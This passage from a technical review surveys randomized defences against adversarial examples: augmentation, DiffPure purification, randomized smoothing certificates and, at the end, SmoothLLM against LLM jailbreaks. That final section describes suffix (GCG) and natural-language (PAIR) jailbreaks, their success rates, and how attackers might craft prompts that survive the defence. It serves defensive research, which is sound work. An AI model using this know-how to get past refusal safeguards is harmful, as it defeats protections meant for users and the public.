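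*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) reports a similar pattern in networks that label every pixel of an image. Input transformations helped markedly when the attacker ignored them, but only marginally when the attacker accounted for them.

### Adversarial examples that survive random changes

Gao and colleagues recommend confining the variance to adversarial inputs. Data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, is a convenient way to test whether image transformations can do this. A model trained on random crops and flips is already largely invariant to them on clean images, so the remaining question is how they affect adversarial examples.

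Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran this test with two kinds of adversarial example in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They made the ordinary kind with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, pushing each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label.

For the other kind, they also trained a group of models that were identical to the target except for their random starting weights. The attack then had to make the target model f₀ give the wrong label while the group's average output f̄ stayed on the right one. In effect, it followed the gradient that reduces

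$$L\big(f_0(x), y_{\text{wrong}}\big) + L\big(\bar f(x), y_{\text{right}}\big)$$

The second term penalises any change that would also fool the other models, so the remaining changes exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. Crawford and colleagues call this weakness an adversarial bug.

They then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training the target model. The attacker had not prepared for these changes in either case.

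| Adversarial example | Keeps the attacker's label | Returns to the right label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made to fool only the target model | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The second row is close to what Gao and colleagues asked for, because the variance falls mainly on attacked images. But the attacker chooses which kind of adversarial example to make, and the ordinary kind is easier because it doesn't require training a group of extra models. If a defence undid only adversarial bugs, a white-box attacker could make ordinary adversarial examples instead.

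The argument from full invariance left a gap by assuming that the model also ignores random changes to attacked images. The first row shows that this is nearly true for ordinary PGD examples and these mild changes. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to training with augmentation, which encourages the model to rely on patterns that survive the random changes, including brittle ones that a person wouldn't notice. PGD then tends to add or remove those same patterns, so its effect survives as well.

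This differs from the result of the four-position padding test, where iterative attacks transferred poorly, and there are at least two possible reasons. Crawford and colleagues' model had trained on the random changes, whereas Xie and colleagues' method required no such training, and a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker push an image well past the point where its label changes. Heavier transformations, such as the 90-pixel crops, may also disrupt an attack that survives mild ones, but an attacker who knows about them can include them in the search, which is how the earlier defences failed.

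The budget also affects which kind of example PGD finds. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the outputs of the other models, relative to the usual distance between images of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255 moved those outputs by less than a tenth of that distance, which suggests they were mostly adversarial bugs. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Random changes might therefore undo some very small attacks on a standard model, but at the usual budget there would be almost no bugs for them to undo.

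By contrast, 36.6% of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained model at 8/255 still fell below the same threshold. If random changes also return those examples to the right label, random transformations could add some protection to adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker who averaged over the changes might find other examples that still fool the model.

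Sitawarin and colleagues combined random transformations with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combined model reached 41.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training alone. The method can probably do better than this, because they generated the training examples with 50 attack steps, while their attack takes more than a thousand steps to level off. They did not try training with a thousand steps on ImageNette because they judged that it would take too much computation.

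## Diffusion purification

BaRT retrained the classifier to ignore random changes. A defender can instead leave the classifier as it is and remove the random changes before classification. Adversarial purification does this by redrawing each input with a generative model trained on clean images. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

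### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. DiffPure uses one trained only on clean images and processes each input in three steps.

1. It shrinks the image's contrast slightly and adds noise z:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;z$$

2. It removes the noise in many small steps. At each step the network n estimates the noise in the image, and DiffPure subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise z_t:

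$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,n(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The factors a and a_t fall as the noise grows, β_t sets how much noise each step removes, and σ_t sets how much it adds. The draw θ consists of the noise from step 1 and all the fresh noise from step 2.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise for a tenth of the full schedule. I calculate that this noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, over five times the attacker's usual limit of 8. An ordinary classifier would misclassify most images with this much noise. For networks that had not trained on noise, Gao and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 23.4% at a noise level of about 31 and 14.7% at about 64. With the denoiser, DiffPure reached 89.0% clean accuracy.

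Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.6% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same type adversarially trained without extra data. The undefended classifier scores 0%. DiffPure also needs no training on any particular attack. Against an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, they reported 55.0% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained only on changes in pixel values.

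"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" attributes the protection to the noise added to the image before the diffusion model denoises it. The paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows, so the noise gradually washes out the attacker's pattern. Too much noise also washes out the object in the picture, so a moderate amount works best.

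### An untested prediction

Gao and colleagues thought DiffPure fitted their one-dimensional model. Adding noise lowers the classifier's invariance, and removing the noise restores it, much as retraining does in the toy task. They argued that with a perfect denoiser, the defended classifier would be as vulnerable as the undefended one. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, its accuracy under attack would then be near 0%.

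They couldn't afford to test this. Attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on one of their graphics cards, and a single ImageNet image exceeded its memory. They reviewed the original evaluation instead and found two weaknesses:

- The attack used only 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 EOT samples, although simpler defences had required more.
- It did not target the diffusion model itself, for instance by looking for a pattern that would survive purification and still fool the classifier.

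The prediction depends on what a perfect denoiser returns. Full invariance requires it to return the attacked image with the attacker's pattern intact, but a diffusion model trained on clean images may replace that pattern with something more typical. If it always returned the clean image, the classifier would be invariant on clean inputs and correct on attacked ones. That would be a success by Gao and colleagues' standard, because the defence would not rely on adding errors on clean images.

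### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

The most serious fault in the original evaluation was its method of computing gradients, which Gao and colleagues had not listed as a problem. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing every denoising step, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one during the attack so that they could compute gradients directly. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the shorter process.

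In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. With 20 steps and 10 draws per step, they reduced accuracy to 56.0%. The original attack had used about ten times as many gradients, so having too few can't have been the main problem. Using more did help, since 200 steps with 20 draws reduced accuracy further, to 48.9%.

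Liu and colleagues also found a bug in AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Nie and colleagues had used. Its version for randomized defences accepted an adversarial example that fooled the model once, even if the model would classify it correctly on the next random draw. Checking each candidate on 20 draws lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62.1% to 56.3%.

*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar result for a larger classifier, using another full-gradient attack. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one draw per prediction.

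| Evaluation | Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 steps × 10 draws | WideResNet-28-10 | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 200 steps × 20 draws | WideResNet-28-10 | 48.9% |
| Lee and Kim, 200 steps × 20 draws | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 200 steps × 20 draws | WideResNet-70-16 | 51.1% |
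| *ADBM* | WideResNet-70-16 | 45.8% |

The two results for 200 steps and 20 draws on the smaller classifier differ by about two points, which is within the sampling error for tests on 512 and 1,024 images.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, came closer to attacking the diffusion model itself. Their attack adds a second goal to fooling the classifier, which is to push each partly denoised image away from the image at the same noise level on the way in:

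$$\mathcal{L}_{dev} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[c(t)\; d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

Here x_t is the image while noise is being added, x′_t is its counterpart during denoising, d is the distance between them and c(t) weights the steps. This gives the attack a useful signal partway through purification, where gradients from the classifier may have faded or exploded. Kang and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier attacks, and by over 10% on ImageNet at 4/255.

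Attacks that use less computation can give badly misleading results for diffusion purification. Lee and Kim measured 81.5% robust accuracy for DiffPure when the attacker computed gradients as if purification left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the large changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images. The approximation works better for simple blurring and compression, which keep the image close to the original.

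### Whether better denoising restores the weakness

No attack in the table within the 8/255 budget brings DiffPure's accuracy near 0%, but its denoiser isn't perfect, so a fairer test of the prediction is whether protection falls as denoising improves. Liu and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network. The last column is this report's own calculation.

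| Denoising steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Conditional robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 49.5% | 21.8% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 36.7% | 50.1% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 45.2% | 55.5% |
| 50 | 85.5% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 47.3% | 55.0% |

More steps recover clean accuracy, and accuracy under attack rises with it. Conditional robust accuracy also rises at first and then levels off, whereas in the toy model it falls throughout. Each extra step also adds fresh noise, as Liu and colleagues point out, so better denoising may not explain the whole rise.

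The strongest support for the prediction comes from a method called GDMP, which guides each denoising step to keep the result similar to the input, whether that input is clean or attacked. Lee and Kim found 87.7% clean accuracy and 38.4% accuracy under attack without guidance, compared with 93.8% and 6.9% under the guidance that best preserved clean accuracy. This is almost exactly what Gao and colleagues described, but Liu and colleagues did not reproduce it. They measured 40.8% accuracy under attack without guidance and 38.2% with the same kind of guidance. Their attack used far fewer gradients. Their unguided clean accuracy was also different, at 91.4% compared with Lee and Kim's 87.7%, so the purifiers may not have had the same settings.

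Majority voting is another test, because in the toy model it returns the classifier to its undefended state. Lee and Kim combined the predictions from several purification runs of the same image. Clean accuracy rose, by 8.2 points with 40 runs at twice the usual number of noising steps, while accuracy under attack stayed level. Conditional robust accuracy therefore fell, but only because its denominator, clean accuracy, grew, as in the toy model at ε = 1. If voting had restored the undefended classifier, accuracy under attack would have collapsed.

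Lee and Kim also designed a purifier that runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs. It reached 55.8% accuracy under attack. That figure can't be credited to combining runs alone, since DiffPure uses only one round per run.

The prediction was therefore partly right. Gao and colleagues were right to distrust the reported robustness, about a third of which disappeared under better attacks. Lee and Kim's evidence suggests they were also right that a purifier can reproduce the attack if it stays too close to its input. But neither removing the noise nor voting generally returned the classifier to 0% accuracy.

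### When the attacker knows the draw

Liu and colleagues credit most of the remaining protection to randomness. They tested this by giving the attacker some or all of the noise that the defence would use, which a white-box attacker normally doesn't know. The attacks had the usual budget of 8/255, and the defence again used the smaller diffusion network.

| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
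| --- | --- |
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| The fresh noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

When the attacker knew both sources of noise, the defence's accuracy fell by about 30 points. It fell much less when the attacker knew only one, so either source can protect the model when the other is exposed. In a second version of the defence, all the randomness came from the initial noise, and revealing that noise removed almost all the protection.

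Only the 16.8% would count as genuine robustness under the definition in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. The other 30 percentage points could come from random draws having different weaknesses, or from an attack that averaged over them too poorly.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by limiting the defence to 128 fixed sets of noise and giving the attacker all of them, so that the attacker could average over every possible draw. The resulting change to the image raised the model's loss only moderately, whereas a change made for one known draw raised it sharply. This suggests that different draws have different weaknesses, but the test used a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer search might find a change that works on more draws.

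Increasing the ordinary attack's steps from 20 to 200 and its draws from 10 to 20 reduced accuracy from 47.3% to 41.0%. At least six points of the 30-point gap were therefore due to an attack with too few steps and draws.

An older argument for randomness has weakened in a similar way. Nie and colleagues found that making the denoising deterministic, while still adding random noise at the start, reduced accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu and colleagues made the corresponding comparison with exact gradients and the stronger attack, and the random version scored 41.0% and the deterministic one 36.2%. Most of the original 31-point difference probably arose because the earlier attacks were less effective against noise added during denoising.

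Adding still more randomness also has the drawback that Gao and colleagues warned of. When Liu and colleagues inserted an extra random correction into DiffPure, accuracy under attack rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. They used the weaker attack, so some of the gain may also come from gradient noise.

### What a denoiser discards

Randomness can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy was still 16.8% when the attacker knew every draw, compared with 0% for the undefended classifier. Someone who knew the original image and the attacker's pattern could still detect the pattern after the noise was added. A change of 8 levels in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 443, roughly ten times the standard deviation of the noise along that direction.

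A linear denoiser shows how the pattern can disappear anyway. Take one pattern of pixel values, and suppose that its strength varies between clean images with standard deviation s. After the defence adds noise of standard deviation τ, the best linear estimate multiplies the pattern's observed strength, measured from its average, by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

With τ = 43, a pattern with s = 430 keeps 99% of its strength, while a pattern with s = 4.3 keeps 1%. The same factor applies to the attacker's changes, so the denoiser removes most of any change along patterns that barely vary in clean images. For a fixed τ, it would do this even if the defender added no noise. Diffusion models are not linear, but they too have to fill in what the noise has obscured, using what they learned in training.

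*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how a purifier responds to small changes in its input and finds that purification rarely restores the original image. More often, it smooths the attacker's changes or redirects them in a consistent direction, which can be enough to prevent the classification error the attacker intended.

The linear example also suggests that a purifier should preserve an attack made from broad, low-frequency patterns, such as gradual shifts in brightness, because natural images vary most in these patterns. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes such an attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result does not confirm Gao and colleagues'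 prediction for the 8/255 budget. It does answer their question by showing that adversarial examples can survive the diffusion process.

Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial patterns as well as noise. Under the stronger attack, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. The training also helped the versions of the defence that they tested against an attacker who knew the random draw, so hiding the draw can't explain the improvement. In a control experiment, further training on clean images alone brought no gain.

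### Comparison with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which needs no random draw, still gives higher accuracy under PGD than diffusion purification. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained network of DiffPure's size with 87.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% under PGD. DiffPure had 90.1% and 46.8%, and their own eight-round purifier had 90.2% and 55.8%.

Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2% with DiffPure's usual amount of noise, and to 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement from the same combination, but they had measured it with adjoint gradients.

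The ImageNet results are less settled. At a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier reached 42.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison and 38.7% for DiffPure, but they used only 20 attack steps. When Liu and colleagues increased their own ImageNet attack from 20 steps and 10 draws to 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3%, so a longer attack may eliminate Lee and Kim's three-point lead. The 200-step attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images.

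## Voting over noisy copies of an image or a prompt

Unlike DiffPure, which removes its noise before classification, randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can move an image before that label can change. This protection is stronger when the classifier labels the noisy copies more consistently, which seems to conflict with the claim that protection fades as a model becomes invariant.

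### The certified radius

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g answers with the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise θ is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr[f(x+\theta) = c], \qquad \theta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

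$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "penguin" and the other 10% "seal". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Any change smaller than R leaves the answer at "penguin". A change of about that size could be one pixel value changed by 163 levels out of 255, or a hundred values changed by 16 levels each.

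The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share labelled "penguin" falls fastest if all the "seal" copies lie beyond a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path. In that case the share becomes

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, the share drops from 90% to 74% when the attacker moves the image by 0.32, and to 50% at 0.64. It drops no faster for any other base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because a classifier with the flat boundary would have the same shares and change its answer just beyond R.

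This worst case actually occurs for a linear classifier. Ford and colleagues' formula also gives 0.64 as the distance to the nearest error for a linear model that misclassifies 10% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear two-class classifier leaves it unchanged.

That explains the last stage of Gao and colleagues' toy model, where the majority vote restored sgn(x). A threshold on a line is a linear classifier, so voting left it unchanged. The boundaries of a neural network aren't flat, so voting over noisy copies can produce a classifier that differs a lot from the original network. We therefore can't use the toy model to predict what happens when a defender smooths a network.

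### What the attacker may know

The certificate is about g, which averages over every possible draw, so it doesn't depend on keeping any draw secret. An attacker with full knowledge of f, σ and the voting rule still can't change g's answer within R. The random draws only estimate the average, and if someone could compute it exactly, the defence would need no randomness.

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. For each certificate they classify 100,000 noisy copies of the image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and allow a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

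An attacker can exploit the sampling in two small ways: by pushing an image almost to the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied, to force an abstention, or by learning the noise in advance. The error probabilities hold when the defender draws fresh noise after the attacker has chosen the image, so they would no longer hold if the defender reused a known set of 100 draws.

A single noisy copy can also carry a guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, studied a classifier that adds noise once and gives whatever label results. If the attacker moves the image by at most ‖δ‖, accuracy falls on average by no more than

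$$2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

When the attacker's distance equals σ, the bound is 38 percentage points. It comes from the overlap between the noise distributions around the original and changed images, and it holds for any base classifier. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report models with more than 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of length 0.5. An attacker can't beat the bound by averaging over draws, but this defence needs the draw to stay unknown, because an attacker who knew the noise could attack f at the noisy image.

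A vote beats a single draw only while most copies are correct, as with the three draws in the earlier penguin table. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an attacker who moves the image by 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the copies correct. If the boundary is flat, moving the image by 0.8 leaves only 37% correct.

### Why invariance helps here

An ordinary classifier misclassifies most images with heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier f on noisy images with the correct labels. Gao and colleagues call the result "trained invariance". The less the noise changes f's predictions, the closer p_A gets to 1 and the larger R becomes.

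The argument from full invariance still holds, but it is about a single model with and without the random draws. Training on noise changes the model, and Ford and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone can make it somewhat more robust.

A useful classifier also cannot be fully invariant to Gaussian noise. The noise can turn any image into any other, though with minute probability, so a classifier that gave the same label for every draw would have to give that label to every image. A useful classifier is invariant to most draws around the images it recognises. Voting uses this partial invariance to protect the classifier, because a small change to the image can only slightly alter the distribution of noisy copies.

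### Gao and colleagues' Gaussian-noise experiment

Gao and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 and interpreted the result as more evidence that invariance removes protection. They attacked networks before and after fine-tuning on noisy images, using the usual budget of 8/255. The attack ran for 100 steps, with 20 draws per step, and aimed to make the model answer "truck" (label 9).

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
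| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

At σ = 0.50, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 12.3% to 71.1% and the attack's success from 0.0% to 18.1%. Both figures also rose in every other row, as Gao and colleagues predicted.

The models are a poor starting point at σ = 0.50 and above, where their accuracy before fine-tuning is barely above 10%. A model that gives every image the same label scores 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Such a model resists this attack but is useless, like the toy classifier that always answered +1.

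Gao and colleagues' appendix doesn't specify which images count towards the success rate, but the 0.0% means little either way. If it covers all test images, the model never answered "truck", even for real trucks. If it covers only images that the model got right, it is based on about one image in eight. Only the first row has a "before" model with much left to attack. In that row, the success rate rose from 52.1% to 63.1% while clean accuracy more than tripled.

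Comparing the four fine-tuned models with each other is more informative. Each was trained to ignore its own level of noise, and the attack's success falls from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise grows. With BaRT, by contrast, fine-tuning left the defence with almost no effect on the attack.

The certificate formula suggests that more noise helps because the effect of a change depends on its length relative to σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, the 8/255 limit allows a change of length at most 1.74. The last column below is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed, assuming that Gao and colleagues measured success only on correctly classified images. It is an upper bound on accuracy under this attack, because an attack that fails to produce "truck" may still produce another wrong label.

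| Noise σ | Longest change within 8/255 | Highest possible accuracy under this attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 14.5σ | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.0σ | 54.9% |
| 0.50 | 3.5σ | 58.2% |
| 1.00 | 1.7σ | 49.7% |

From σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.50, clean accuracy drops 12.5 points while the ceiling nearly doubles. Errors on clean images can't easily account for that. At σ = 1.00, the lost clean accuracy outweighs the further fall in attack success.

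This is fairly good evidence that a model can gain robustness by learning to ignore noise, though more measurements would strengthen it. An attack aimed at any wrong label would succeed more often. Heavier noise also makes gradients harder to estimate, and the attack used the same 20 draws at every noise level, so some of the decline in success may be gradient masking. Gao and colleagues also didn't report how the fine-tuned networks perform without noise, a result that would show how much of the robustness comes from the training and how much from the vote.

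### How large the certificates are

Certificates don't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing, but they cover only small changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Cohen and colleagues reported the following certified accuracies for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. The second column shows how much each of the 150,528 pixel values would change if a change of that size were spread evenly over them.

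| Certified distance | As a change to every pixel value | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The usual per-pixel budgets allow changes much larger than these radii. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' method can certify is about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. At σ = 1.00, it therefore could not certify any image against changes of 8/255 per value.

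Adversarially trained networks score much higher at larger budgets, such as the 39.1% at 4/255 in Lee and Kim's ImageNet comparison, but a better attack could lower that number. The 12% holds against any attack, with a small allowance for sampling error.

Some certified methods use no randomness. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest of these they found, by Wong and others, which trains a network so that its robustness can be proved layer by layer. With a network of the same small size, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest distances, and with a larger network it certified more at every distance. Smoothing did better here because it works with any network, including ones too large for the alternatives to handle. However, its guarantees hold with high probability, while the other method's are exact.

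In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) still describe randomized smoothing as the state of the art among certified methods because of this advantage. They improve it by giving each pixel value its own amount of noise. Pixels that the classifier hardly needs can take heavy noise, while important ones get less, which raises p_A.

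The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid instead of a ball, with more room along the noisier pixels. If pixel i has noise scale σᵢ, and R is the radius that the same shares would give under uniform noise of scale 1, the attacker can't change the answer as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2} \le R$$

An attacker limited only by overall distance would attack the pixels with the least noise, so the guaranteed ball has radius R times the smallest σᵢ. Hong and colleagues report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii, where the earlier figures were lowest. This gain is relative, so it would raise an accuracy of 10% to about 28%. For Gaussian noise, their per-pixel guarantee still shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it remains below 8/255 on large images.

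### Invariance to changes that matter

A larger certificate isn't always better, because a model can also be invariant to things it should notice.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* attacks models by changing an image until people would label it differently, while the model's label stays the same. For handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. The automated version of the attack finds a training image of another digit, shifts and rotates it to match the original as closely as possible, and then copies as much of the difference into the original as the limit on changes allows.

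One target was a model with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But people no longer saw the original digit in many of them, and the model agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

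The proof was correct, but the budget was too large for the task because it included changes that turn one digit into another. Adversarial training had the same effect. On digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

The certificates for photographs are too small for this to matter much yet. In the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing the main object with a pineapple or a strawberry takes a change of length 19 or 22, while the certified distances are 3 or less. A smaller change could alter the meaning of an image whose subject is very small. Even with noise and voting, a defender who wants invariance has to decide which changes the model should ignore.

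### SmoothLLM: the same vote for text

Large language models have a similar weakness. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. Some automated attacks append a string of apparently meaningless characters, called a suffix, to the request.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix cut the attack's success to below 1% for some kinds of change. (The text and a figure caption disagree about which kinds.) Their defence uses this in four steps:

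1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, without needing to know whether or where there is a suffix.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides which answers are harmful, and the majority wins.
4. The user receives one of the answers on the winning side.

The language model needs no retraining, because it can usually still answer an ordinary request that contains a few typing errors. This is close to the second form of decoupling that Gao and colleagues asked for, in which answers vary on attacked inputs but stay the same on clean ones.

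Robey and colleagues back the method with a formula, which rests on an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. If a is the chance that one altered copy has at least k changes in the suffix, the vote stops the attack with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

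The attacked prompts for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes in the suffix are enough to break the attack, a single altered copy breaks it 78% of the time, and voting over ten copies raises the defence's success rate to 99%. If twelve changes are needed, a single copy breaks the attack 9% of the time, and voting lowers the rate to about 0.1%.

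The formula for text gives a weaker kind of guarantee than Cohen and colleagues' certificate, which covers every change within the radius, however the attacker found it. The formula covers only suffixes that break easily, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

The sharp threshold at k is also an idealisation, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge. More realistically, an altered suffix would keep working with some probability. If one in five suffixes with eight or more changes still worked, a single copy would break the attack 62% of the time, and the ten-copy vote would stop it 87% of the time, down from 99%. Extra copies would bring that rate back up as long as each copy breaks the attack more than half the time. If more than about 36% of those suffixes kept working, extra copies would help the attacker.

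### Results, and attacks in ordinary language

Without a defence, a suffix attack called GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% using random character swaps and more than six copies of each prompt. With only two copies and 10% of the characters changed, it cut success to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Both models date from 2023, so these rates don't carry over to current chatbots.

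Robey and colleagues also tried an attack designed to beat the defence. The vote has no usable gradient, so they optimised suffixes against a smooth approximation of it, and these did no better than suffixes optimised against the undefended model. This is only weak evidence that the defence is robust, because BaRT looked much stronger than it was when attackers relied on approximations of its transformations.

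A simple filter without randomness does about as well against GCG. Rejecting prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability also brought the attack's success to near zero, because its strings of meaningless characters are easy to recognise. The random changes therefore aren't clearly worth the extra computation against this attack.

Voting over noisy copies does more than the filter against attacks written in ordinary language. On one such attack, PAIR, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate by 60% relative to the undefended models, compared with 32% for the filter. Success fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. A limited effect is to be expected under the fragility assumption, because a persuasive paragraph remains persuasive with a few typing errors.

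Voting over noisy copies protects prompts less well than images. An attacker of a smoothed image classifier can't find a change within the certified radius that survives the noise. A jailbreak attacker has no such limit and can write any prompt, including one that withstands random changes as well as an honest request does. With Crawford and colleagues' adversarial images, the attacker could also choose the kind that survived random changes.

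The defence also makes models somewhat worse at ordinary requests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Larger changes lowered accuracy further. They also made the measured jailbreak rate less reliable, because models sometimes replied that the question made no sense and the automatic check counted that reply as a successful jailbreak.

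Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the drop in score on a test of following instructions. It classifies a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy gets a harmful answer. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt. They report similar robustness, which is puzzling because, under the rule as written, the model would answer the original attacked prompt whenever the random changes made the attack fail in even one copy.

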